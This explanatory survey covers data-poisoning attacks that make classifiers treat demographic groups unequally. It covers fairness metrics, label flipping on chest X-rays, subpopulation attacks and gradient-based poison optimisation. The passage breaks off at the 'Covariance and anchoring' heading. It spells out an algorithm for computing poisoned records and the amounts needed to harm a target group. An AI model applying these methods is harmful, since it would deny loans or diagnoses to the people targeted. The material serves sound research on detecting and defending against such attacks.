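# Data poisoning that biases machine-learning models for or against particular groups

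## What data poisoning is and how unequal treatment of groups is measured

Data poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In both cases the attackers wanted to make the system useless for everyone.

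A narrower kind of poisoning can leave a model accurate overall while making it treat one group of people worse, or better, than another. Several research teams described such attacks in 2020. A fairness attack is a poisoning attack that aims to widen the difference in how a model treats two groups. The definition includes the aim because models also learn unequal treatment from skewed records or careless labelling, without any tampering. This ordinary bias can look much the same from the outside.

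### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a few classes. A lender's classifier, for instance, takes an applicant's income, debts and years in the job and returns "approve" or "refuse". A training algorithm derives the rule for deciding from past cases whose outcomes the lender knows. Each case becomes a training example, which consists of a list of numbers, called features, and a label, here "repaid" or "defaulted". The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model's answers fit the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the fit by assigning a penalty to each wrong or low-confidence answer, and the algorithm searches for parameters that make the total penalty small.

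A chart can show each applicant as a point, with income on one axis and debt on the other. Training a linear model means finding a straight line, called the decision boundary, that puts most applicants who repaid on one side and most of those who defaulted on the other. With more features the boundary becomes a surface, and in a neural network that surface curves, but the decision still depends on which side of it the applicant falls.

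Every training example influences the boundary, because each adds a term to the total penalty. The training algorithm treats planted examples the same way as honest ones. If the clean data are $D$ and the poison is $D_p$, the algorithm minimises the penalty over $D \cup D_p$ while its owner believes it is minimising the penalty over $D$. If an attacker adds a few dozen fake defaulters among one group's reliable payers, the line with the lowest total penalty may now place some of those payers on the side where applicants are refused.

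*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) plots the effect of poisoning on a toy problem with two features. The poisoning tilts the model's decision boundary only slightly, yet more of the disadvantaged group lands on the unfavourable side and more of the advantaged group on the favourable side. This can happen even if group membership is not one of the model's features, because the two groups tend to have different values for the features it does use.

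### Attacks on the data, the model and the inputs

Poisoning happens before or during training. An evasion attack happens afterwards and leaves the model unchanged, but alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud. Poisoning is better suited to harming a whole group, because it changes the model's answers for people who have not altered their inputs and may never learn of the attack, while evasion affects only the altered inputs.

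Model poisoning tampers directly with a model's parameters or training updates, rather than with its training data. Vassilev and colleagues find it mostly in federated learning and in the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful update. In the supply chain, a company builds on a model or training code from someone else.

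Poisoning attacks also differ in whose results they spoil. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, put most of them on one scale. For any set of people $g$, define

$$\text{damage}(g) = P(\text{poisoned model errs} \mid g) - P(\text{clean model errs} \mid g).$$

The attacker chooses a target set and wants to do a lot of damage there. Damage to everyone else is a side effect, which a careful attacker keeps near zero.

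- In an availability attack the target is everybody. The attacker wants overall accuracy to collapse, and anyone who monitors accuracy will usually notice.
- In a targeted attack the target is one input or a handful, chosen in advance: this applicant, that photograph.
- A subpopulation attack lies between those extremes. The attacker picks a recognisable part of the population, such as women with a certain level of education, and tries to raise the error rate for all its members, including people whose records the attacker has never seen.
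- A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or, in a loan application, a requested sum ending in 37 cents. Ordinary inputs get ordinary answers. The attacker therefore has to reach the data twice, once at training time to plant the trigger and again at the time of use to show it.

Jagielski and colleagues noted that attackers needed a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, for the availability and backdoor attacks known by 2020. A subpopulation attack can work with a far smaller share because it only has to outweigh the honest examples near its target.

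Subpopulation attacks and fairness attacks overlap, but the attackers have different goals. A subpopulation attacker tries to cause errors within one group, whereas a fairness attacker tries to widen the difference in how the model treats two groups, and can do so by making the model favor one of them.

### What an attacker might want

The simplest aim of data poisoning is to harm a group. Solans and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to disadvantage certain people or deepen a disadvantage they already have. Their example is a developer who samples the training data for a crime-prediction tool so that the tool disadvantages those people.

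Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, name two more motives. An attacker may want to profit by tilting credit or loan decisions in their own favour. Or they may want to poison a model that a government agency uses, to make it appear unfair and lose its value and credibility.

An attacker who wants to discredit an agency needs to hide the tampering but wants auditors or journalists to find the bias. A routine fairness audit therefore helps this attacker. It is an obstacle to attackers who want cheap loans or want to hurt a minority quietly, because they need the bias itself to go unnoticed.

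### Who can reach the training data

Many people are in a position to poison training data. Anyone who publishes on the web may be writing some of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so Jagielski and colleagues point out that a few Reddit accounts would have been enough to get a page in. Phone users may also supply training data, since Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android handsets. Annotators, whom developers pay to label examples, can mislabel them, and survey respondents can lie. Insiders can do any of this and can also delete records, which outsiders rarely can. Suppliers of ready-made datasets and models can poison what they supply, and their customers seldom inspect every row or parameter.

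Each of these people can change only part of the training data, which affects the kind of attack they can carry out. An annotator controls the labels but not the examples. A web publisher often controls only the examples, because someone else labels them, and poisoning under that restriction is called a clean-label attack. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples but cannot change existing ones, which fits an outsider who puts material online and waits for a developer to collect it.

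Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker trains a similar model, computes poison that works against it, and hopes that the poison transfers to the real one. Papers define these terms differently, however. Solans and colleagues call their attacker black-box even though that attacker holds data drawn from the same source as the target's training set. Vassilev and colleagues call the same assumption "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. A black-box success in the fairness papers of 2020 therefore does not show what a complete outsider could do.

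### Measuring unequal treatment: a loan example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, half are good applicants, who would repay, and half are bad applicants, who would not. A model trained on clean data approves 90% of A's good applicants and 20% of its bad ones, and 80% of B's good applicants and 20% of its bad ones. An attacker then poisons the training data. The new model's approval rates for A stay the same, but it approves only 56% of B's good applicants and 12% of its bad ones.

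| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| A: good applicants approved | 405 of 450 | 405 of 450 |
| A: bad applicants approved | 90 of 450 | 90 of 450 |
| B: good applicants approved | 40 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| B: bad applicants approved | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Approval rate, A and B | 55% and 50% | 55% and 34% |
| Approval ratio (B to A) | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.05 | 0.21 |
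| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% |

The approval ratio divides the lower group's approval rate by the higher group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the clean model passes at 0.91 and the poisoned one fails at 0.62. The rule comes from American guidelines on hiring, not lending, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a news item from SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals. But the commission's summary of the plan, quoted in the National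 Law Review before the vote, stated that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Poisoning experiments use 0.8 only as a benchmark, so the rescission does not affect their results.

The three gaps are differences, not ratios. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who really is creditworthy. The statistical parity gap compares approval rates and ignores who deserved what:

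$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)|.$$

The equal-opportunity gap makes the same comparison among deserving applicants only:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B, Y=1)|.$$

The true positive rate is the share of deserving applicants who are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving applicants who are approved. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences between the groups on these two rates. In the example, the poisoned model's differences are 0.34 and 0.08, so its equalized-odds gap is 0.34. Papers abbreviate both this measure and the equal-opportunity gap as "EOD", so readers comparing figures across papers have to check which measure each one uses.

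Accuracy barely changes, with a net eight extra mistakes in a thousand decisions. The poisoned model wrongly refuses twelve more good applicants from B, but because it is harsher on good and bad applicants alike, it also correctly refuses four more bad ones. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, the target damage is 0.08 and the collateral damage is zero. Group B's size limits how much any such attack can lower overall accuracy. A model that refused every applicant from B would still score 81.5%.

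The measures can disagree, and an attacker can exploit that. In the clean-model example, some of B's bad applicants might want loans they will not repay. They poison the data so that the model approves 50% of B's bad applicants instead of 20%, without changing how it treats anyone else. B's approval rate rises to 65%, against A's 55%. The ratio, now A's rate over B's, is 0.85 and passes the four-fifths test. The equal-opportunity gap stays at 0.10 because the approval rates for good applicants have not changed. Only the equalized-odds gap gives a clear signal, rising from 0.10 to 0.30. The statistical parity gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10, but because it is an absolute value, it does not show that the advantage has moved from A to B.

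Any measure that uses $Y$ also depends on correct records of who was creditworthy. In the first attack, the model refuses 22 of B's 50 good applicants. If the attacker also marks those 22 as bad in the lender's test data, B appears to have only 28 good applicants, all of whom the model approves. The measured equal-opportunity gap is then 0.10, the same as for the clean model, and measured accuracy rises to 85.9%. The statistical parity gap is still 0.21 because it doesn't use labels. Solans and colleagues use untainted data to measure the effects of their attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues use a separate test set that the attacker never touches. This is the right way to find out what poisoning does, but a real lender may not have such data.

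### Poisoning rates and the three standard datasets

Experimenters state the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, usually the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Mehrabi and colleagues use this definition, but Jagielski and colleagues divide by the size of the targeted group, which gives a much higher rate for the same attack. In a training set with the make-up of the loan example, 50 poisoned rows aimed at group B would be a rate of 5% by the first method and 50% by the second.

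Much of the work on tables of personal data relies on three public datasets:

- COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled, describes more than 6,000 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years.
- German Credit contains credit profiles with 20 attributes per person, and the task is to tell good credit risks from bad ones.
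- Adult has 48,843 rows of demographic information, from which a model must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

All three datasets are small by current standards. When Jagielski and colleagues split Adult by education, race and gender together, they kept only the subgroups with between 10 and 100 data points. For a subgroup that small, a poisoning rate of 100% relative to the subgroup's size can mean adding a few dozen rows.

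## Changing labels and samples for one group

The simplest way to bias a classifier against a group is to change that group's labels. For example, an attacker who can edit the label file for a set of chest X-rays could change some women's labels from "pneumonia" to "healthy" and leave the rest of the data unchanged. A model trained on the edited file to detect pneumonia will miss it more often in women. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of how it works.

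### Which patients the model loses first

X-rays are ambiguous. Among all women whose X-rays look a certain way, suppose that a share $p$ really has pneumonia. The attacker flips a share $r$ of the women's positive labels at random. Only $1-r$ of the true cases then keep their positive label, so the training data show pneumonia with frequency

$$\tilde{p} = (1-r)\,p.$$

An ideal learner with unlimited data reproduces these frequencies and answers "pneumonia" whenever $\tilde{p}$ exceeds one half, which means whenever

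$$p > \frac{0.5}{1-r}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 with no flips and rises to 0.56 when the attacker flips 10% of the labels, to 0.67 at 25% and to 0.83 at 40%. The model therefore misses doubtful cases first. It starts to miss women with $p = 0.6$ once the attacker has flipped 17% of the labels, but it finds women with $p = 0.95$ until the flips reach 47%. At 50% the threshold is 1, and the model misses every woman with pneumonia.

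The formula is a special case of a standard result on label noise. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) states the result for flips in both directions, where the frequency of positive labels is a linear function of the true probability. Flipping labels in one direction changes the ideal learner's answers, but flipping equal shares of positive and negative labels does not. If the attacker flipped a share $r$ of each, $\tilde{p}$ would be $(1-2r)p + r$, which exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, for any $r$ below one half.

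An insider might delete records instead. Deleting a share $d$ of the women's positive records raises the threshold to $1/(2-d)$, so deleting half of them does as much harm as flipping a quarter. Flipping has a larger effect per record because it removes a positive example and adds a negative one. An outsider who can only add records must add one wrongly labelled copy of every original positive record to match a flip rate of 50%. If the data contain 1,000 women with pneumonia, eliminating the diagnosis for women takes 500 flips, 1,000 additions or 1,000 deletions.

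### The model has to be able to recognise the group

All this assumes that the model can treat women's X-rays differently from men's, even though sex is not one of its inputs. Let $q$ be the probability, given only the image, that the patient is a woman. If pneumonia looks the same in both sexes, positive labels now occur in the training data with frequency $(1-rq)\,p$. When sex can be reliably inferred from the images, $q$ is near 1 for women and near 0 for men, so only women lose diagnoses. If the images contain no information about sex, $q$ equals the women's share of patients for every image. With equal numbers of men and women and a quarter of women's positive labels flipped, the threshold then rises to 0.57 for both sexes, rather than to 0.67 for women alone.

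Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derived the general version of this argument and tested it on skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They trained models to predict age, sex, race or skin type from the images, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC for sex was only 0.64 on retinal images but at least 0.98 on chest X-rays. They then mislabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Where the group's AUC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group was mostly unaffected. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and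 Glocker, 2025) attributes the low-AUC results to the small share of mislabelled images in the whole dataset. The affected group mostly recovers because the model applies what it learned from the other group's correct labels.

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, tested whether the attack still works when the group is harder to recognise. They used lung-cancer screening scans that an existing model had condensed into lists of 1,408 numbers, from which a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). When they flipped an increasing share of one sex's cancer labels, the equal-opportunity gap rose close to 1. They then transformed the numbers to make sex much harder to identify (AUC 0.669) and repeated the attack, and the gap never exceeded 0.046. This is good evidence that recognisability drives the gap, but weaker evidence that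 patients were safe, because a model that misses cancers equally often in men and women also has a small gap.

*BiasICL* (2025) put medical images with labels skewed by group into the prompts of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Most of the models picked up the skew from these examples without further training. They were worse at recognising a patient's sex than older models built for X-rays, and the paper predicts that they will become more susceptible to skewed examples as they get better at recognising it.

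### Subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues developed label flipping into a general method for an outsider who can only add examples to the training data. The attacker uses a separate dataset from the same source as the victim's to choose a target group and create the poisoned examples.

If the data carry annotations such as race, age or education, the attacker can choose a target group by picking a combination of values. Otherwise the attacker trains a neural network on the separate dataset and clusters the examples by their internal representations in the network, producing, say, 100 groups of similar examples. A cluster may not match any group that people would name, but it is easier to attack because a network already treats its members similarly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack added an average of about 33 percentage points of error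 in the five worst cases when clusters came from the network's last layer, compared with 19 when they came from the raw pixels.

The attacker then copies examples of the chosen group from the separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. A rate of 1 means one poisoned example for each clean member of the group. This is equivalent to a flip rate of 50%, the threshold at which the ideal learner switches to the wrong label. Jagielski and colleagues trained models on the combined data and measured target and collateral damage.

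The headline results are striking. According to the paper's introduction, 126 poisoned points produced 74% error on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation, out of 25,000 training images. (The results table gives 74 points as the *rise* in error, and an average size of 144 for that cluster.) On UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the model had to predict gender, 29 points among 7,000 raised one group's error by 50 percentage points. Both figures describe the single worst-hit group, and the averages are lower:

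| Data and model, at a rate of 1 | Groups chosen by | Worst group | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large image model | clustering | 74 | 62 | 52 |
| UTKFace, large image model | clustering | 50 | 39 | 33 |
| IMDB film reviews, BERT language model | clustering | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Adult, small network | clustering | 38 | 34 | 24 |
| Adult, small network | annotation | 47 | 21 | 15 |
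| UTKFace, last layer trained only | annotation | 40 | 14 | 9 |

*Rise in error on the targeted group, in percentage points, from Jagielski and colleagues.*

Even the right-hand column overstates the attack's typical effect, because it averages only the ten worst results. Those results were selected after the test, so the average is also higher than an attacker who commits to one group in advance should expect. Some groups are so small that a few test examples can change the result a lot. The worst annotated group on Adult had 31 points of damage at a rate of 0.5, 47 at a rate of 1 and only 25 at a rate of 2.

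The annotated groups matter most here because someone with a grudge would choose them. At a rate of 2, accuracy on Adult fell from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for people over 60 in the dataset's Latino and Middle Eastern category, and by 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The face model received only pixels, so it must have distinguished these groups by appearance.

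Collateral damage was usually between zero and 1.5 points and reached 2.9 for the large face model. When the attacker did not know the victim's model and built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, average damage to the five worst groups dropped from 62 points to 16. Adjusting the pixels of the poisoned faces as well as their labels raised average damage on the small face model from 8 points to as much as 39, but took over five hours of computing per attack. A version that needed less computing did not help against the large model.

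Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no algorithm alone can defend learners that decide group by group. In their tests on real data, however, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even at a poisoning rate of 2.

### Which groups and which models are easier to poison

Jagielski and colleagues left open why one group lost 40 points and another almost none. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked 2,736 demographic groups in Adult, using a linear model and stronger attacks that compute the poisoned examples. For each group, they measured the smallest number of poisoned examples, relative to the size of the whole training set, that made the model misclassify half the group.

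This number could be predicted by comparing how well two models fit the clean data. One is the clean model, and the other is the best-fitting model among those that get at least half the group wrong. If the second model fits almost as well as the first, the attacker can push the decision boundary across the group without honest data nearby pulling it back. If every model that gets at least half the group wrong also misclassifies many other people, their records pull the boundary back, and the attacker has to outweigh them too. Group size and the clean model's accuracy on the group did not predict the number.

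The amount of poison an attack needs depends on where the group's records lie relative to everyone else's, which is hard to guess from the group's description. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs that differed only in the "relationship" column. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set (about 1,100 records) for the women marked "not in family", but 2% (about 310) for those marked "unmarried".

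A linear model has one straight boundary, so an attack cannot shift it in one place and leave it unchanged everywhere else. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested more flexible models. On artificial data with two features, the attack barely moved a linear classifier's boundary, but the boundary of a network with two layers of 300 units bent around the poisoned cluster. They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on Adult, online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, and photographs of celebrities. When the target group had two wrong labels for every right one, the attack did 89%, 45% and 22% more damage to the largest models than to the smallest on the three datasets, respectively.

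Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For a group of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a medium-sized one lost 82. For large groups, the comment models ended up within 2 points of each other. The smallest groups lost little accuracy, an average of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, although two thirds of their labels were wrong. An ideal learner would have misclassified those groups entirely. The real models apparently never distinguished them from similar examples with correct labels, and kept classifying them the same way.

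Gupta and colleagues found that bigger groups are easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found no link with size. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure the amount of poison. Gupta and colleagues scale it to the group, so a group ten times larger receives ten times as many wrong labels, while Rose and colleagues measure it against the whole dataset. The two studies also used different models. All of them are tiny by the standards of 2026, and it is not known whether the trend with model size continues up to current systems.

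### Chest X-rays: the study by Kulkarni and colleagues

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out the attack described at the start of this section on 26,684 public chest X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had released the images for a pneumonia-detection contest. The researchers targeted 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of the two. For each group, they flipped 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pneumonia labels to "no finding" in both the training and the validation data. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet121, five times on different splits and tested it on images with untouched labels.

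Their main measure is the false negative rate, the share of pneumonia patients whom the model classifies as healthy. It equals one minus the true positive rate, so a difference in it between two groups is an equal-opportunity gap. They subtracted the false negative rate of all patients from that of the group, fitted a logistic curve to this difference across seven flip rates, and called the slope the group's vulnerability. A positive score means that the group's false negative rate rises relative to the overall rate as more labels are flipped.

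| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Men and boys under 20 | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Men 20–40 | 2.19 | 3.24 | 2.41 |
| Men 40–60 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| Men 60–80 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.36 |
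| Women and girls under 20 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Women 20–40 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Women 40–60 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Women 60–80 | 2.72 | 1.98 | 2.25 |

*Vulnerability scores from Kulkarni and colleagues. The three groups over 80 are left out because they had too few images.*

Kulkarni and colleagues used two much larger outside X-ray collections, CheXpert (191,023 usable images) and MIMIC (230,711), only for testing. The bias mostly persisted in these collections. The attack on 60-to-80-year-olds scored almost the same in all three collections, although that age group makes up 24% of the RSNA training images and about 40% of the other two. The attack on under-20s did not transfer, but the outside collections contain no children and hardly anyone under 20, which makes them a poor test of that attack.

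The attack also affected groups that look similar to the target. When the researchers targeted men and boys under 20, women and girls of the same age scored 2.45. When they targeted the women and girls, the men and boys scored 1.99 and the targets scored −0.18. This fits the condition about recognising the group, because youth may be easier to detect from an X-ray than youth and sex together.

That negative score does not show that women and girls under 20 are safe from the attack. Only about 433 training images and 137 test images came from this group, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn that their score can mislead for small groups. They also report that the attack reduced performance for every group they targeted. The ranking of groups depends heavily on the formula used to compute vulnerability. The published score has a weak positive correlation with group size, but under two other formulas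 tested in an appendix, smaller groups are clearly more vulnerable (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 with group size).

The comparison between women and men is no more reliable. With two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, men scored higher than women (4.31 against 3.70, and 5.48 against 3.46). Only the age result held for all three networks, with under-20s the most vulnerable and 40-to-60-year-olds the least. The scores are also oddly symmetrical: when women are the target, they score 3.91 and men score exactly −3.91. Scores based on the size of the differences would be unlikely to be exact opposites, because there are not equal numbers of women and men. This suggests that the fit used only whether a group did better or worse than the whole. If so, the score measures how sharply a group switches between the two, and is a poor guide to how many extra patients the model misses.

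Medical labels include outlines of organs or lesions as well as diagnoses. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) simulates errors in the outlines used to train segmentation models by shrinking or enlarging them in a chosen share of one group's images. The paper studies biased annotation, but an attacker could make the same edits.

### Is the attack undetectable?

Kulkarni and colleagues call their attack undetectable, meaning that it harms the target group without significantly changing the model's overall performance. Cruder poisoning does change overall performance. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, a 2026 study of Parkinson's disease prediction, adding biased records and noise to the training data cut a decision tree's accuracy by 7 to 10 points in the analyses by race, age and gender, a loss that any routine check would detect.

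In the X-ray attack, flipping 75% of women's pneumonia labels did not significantly change the AUC for women, but the model missed significantly more of the women who were ill. The derivation above predicts both results. Flipping multiplies every woman's apparent probability of pneumonia by the same factor, so the ranking of women from least to most likely to be ill stays the same, and AUC measures only that ranking. But the diagnosis threshold is the same for both sexes, and it is now too high for women.

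A hospital that looked only at overall performance, or only at AUC, could miss the attack. It could find the attack by comparing women's false negative rates before and after, using correct labels, as Kulkarni and colleagues did, so "undetectable" is too strong a word. They also recommend analysis by subgroup. The attack can single out women only if the model can recognise them, and Jones and colleagues show that this is when a gap opens between the groups. If the model can't recognise the group, measures of fairness between groups show no gap, but the harm then falls on everyone.

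Such a table can still miss the poisoning. Patients under 20 started with a lower false negative rate than patients overall. With half of their pneumonia labels flipped, their rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and with 75% flipped it was 5 points above. Somewhere between those two levels the rates were equal, and an auditor comparing the group with the average would have found no disparity. Only a comparison with a clean model would have shown the damage, and the owner of poisoned data may not have a clean model. Many medical datasets also lack records of age, sex or race, so auditors can't make the table at all.

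The labels used to check a model may be wrong too. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, measured how much this matters using about 192,000 mammograms, which a model had to classify by whether the breast tissue was dense. They grouped the patients by make of scanner, which a model could identify perfectly. For one make at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense.

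When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled dense breasts as non-dense in images from Fujifilm scanners, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the model's true positive rate fell from 0.923 to 0.750 for Fujifilm images and hardly changed for other makes. When they did the same to images from Hologic scanners, which supplied 89%, the effect depended on the validation labels. They used the validation set to choose a decision threshold that would produce false alarms on 10% of negative cases. With correct validation labels, the true positive rate for Hologic images was 0.898, close to the clean model's 0.915. With validation labels biased in the same way as the training labels, it was 0.518. The model correctly gave many of the mislabelled dense breasts high scores, but these were counted as false alarms. Bringing the apparent false-alarm rate down to 10% required a threshold so high that the model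 missed nearly half of the truly dense Hologic images. The real false-alarm rate for Hologic images was about 1%.

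## Computing the poison that widens the gap between groups

An attacker who mislabels one group's records at random wastes many of them, because they lie too far from the decision boundary to change anyone's outcome. An attacker who can add only a few dozen records does better to compute where to place each one. Several research teams have written algorithms that search for the records that open the widest gap between two groups once the victim has trained on them.

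### A maximisation with a minimisation inside it

The victim trains on the clean data $D$ and the poison $D_p$ together, choosing the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D \cup D_p).$$

The attacker looks for the records that make those parameters as unfair as possible:

$$\max_{D_p}\; U\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big).$$

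Here $U$ is a measure of unfairness, which the attacker computes on separate validation data. This is a bilevel, or two-level, problem because the attacker must solve the victim's training problem before evaluating $U$. The victim's algorithm follows fixed rules, so an attacker who knows it can work out in advance what the model will learn from any given poison.

Testing candidate records one at a time would take a training run for each. Computing a gradient is quicker, because it gives the direction to move a record that raises $U$ fastest. But the gaps between groups are calculated from counts of yes-or-no decisions, and moving one poisoned record slightly usually changes no decisions. The gap then stays the same and its gradient is zero, so an attacker who wants to use gradients has to replace the gap with a smoother measure.

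### Moving a record uphill

Solans and colleagues wanted to lower the approval ratio between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group. As a smooth replacement they used the model's own penalties on relabelled validation data. Everyone in the disadvantaged group $B$ gets the label "approve" ($+1$), everyone in the advantaged group $A$ gets "refuse" ($-1$), and the attacker maximises the total penalty $\ell$:

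$$U(\theta) = \sum_{i \in B} \ell(x_i, +1; \theta) \;+\; \frac{|B|}{|A|} \sum_{j \in A} \ell(x_j, -1; \theta).$$

The total is large when the model refuses people in $B$ and approves people in $A$. The fraction in front of the second sum gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes. The formula does not depend on who deserved approval or on the model's accuracy. If the poisoned model remains accurate, that is because only a small amount of poison was added.

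The difficult step is to find out how the trained parameters respond when a poisoned record $x$ moves. At the end of training the slope of the training loss is zero. If $x$ moves a little, the parameters must shift so that the slope returns to zero, and this condition determines the shift. For a linear classifier the gradient is then

$$\nabla_x U = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L})^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta U.$$

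The factors, from right to left, give the effect of the parameters on unfairness, the stiffness of the trained model, and the record's push on training. In the simplest case, training means averaging $n$ clean numbers and one poisoned number. The last two factors and the minus sign multiply to $1/(n+1)$, which is how far the average moves when the poisoned number moves by one. Each poisoned record therefore has less effect when there is more clean data.

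The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a real record at random and reverse its label. A record that the model already classifies correctly tends to sit where the gradient is zero, and the search would never start.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus this record.
3. Compute the gradient and move the record a short step along it. If a feature leaves the range found in the training data, pull it back to the nearest allowed value.
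4. Repeat until unfairness stops rising.

To create many poisoned records, the attacker can start with a full set and improve each record in turn, or add and optimise records one at a time. The second method is faster but leaves the early records less well optimised. The range limit in the third step is the only check on plausibility, so the attack could produce an impossible record, such as a defendant with 1.7 juvenile felonies.

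A black-box attacker runs the same steps on a substitute model. Solans and colleagues tested this attack and the white-box version on 2,000 artificial records and then on the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,167 people and 18 features. On the artificial data, the attacks did more harm when the two groups already differed a lot. The gap grew mainly because the poisoned model approved more of the undeserving members of the advantaged group. It refused slightly fewer deserving members of the disadvantaged group than before the attack. On COMPAS, errors shifted against the disadvantaged group and in favour of the advantaged one.

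The white-box attack on COMPAS grew steadily stronger as the researchers added poison. The black-box attack did the same up to a poisoning rate of about 20%, then became erratic. Above that rate, it sometimes made the model more unfair, but it also cut accuracy so sharply that the victim could easily notice. An older attack that aims only to cause errors had much less effect on fairness, so the unfairness is not just a by-product of damaging the model.

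Solans and colleagues also took poison computed for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and trained other kinds of model on it. The poison worked well against naive Bayes and support vector machines, including one with a curved boundary, but had a weaker effect on decision trees and random forests (collections of trees). This is probably because a tree divides the data with a series of cut-offs on single features, so it can isolate a cluster of unusual records and treat the rest much as before.

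A recent retest found the attack less effective. In a master's thesis, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) ran it at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 15% on five datasets, including COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. The attack had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy or statistical parity gap of ordinary logistic regression, even though the attacker's substitute model was also a logistic regression. It did affect models trained under fairness constraints. In preliminary runs, higher rates made the accuracy of every model collapse.

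This result is a reason to doubt that a few percent of computed poison reliably biases an ordinary linear model, but it is not a refutation. The thesis describes optimising a single point in each run, whereas Solans and colleagues optimised many. Its significance test also pooled signed gaps across the five datasets, so shifts in opposite directions in different datasets could cancel out.

### Covariance and anchoring

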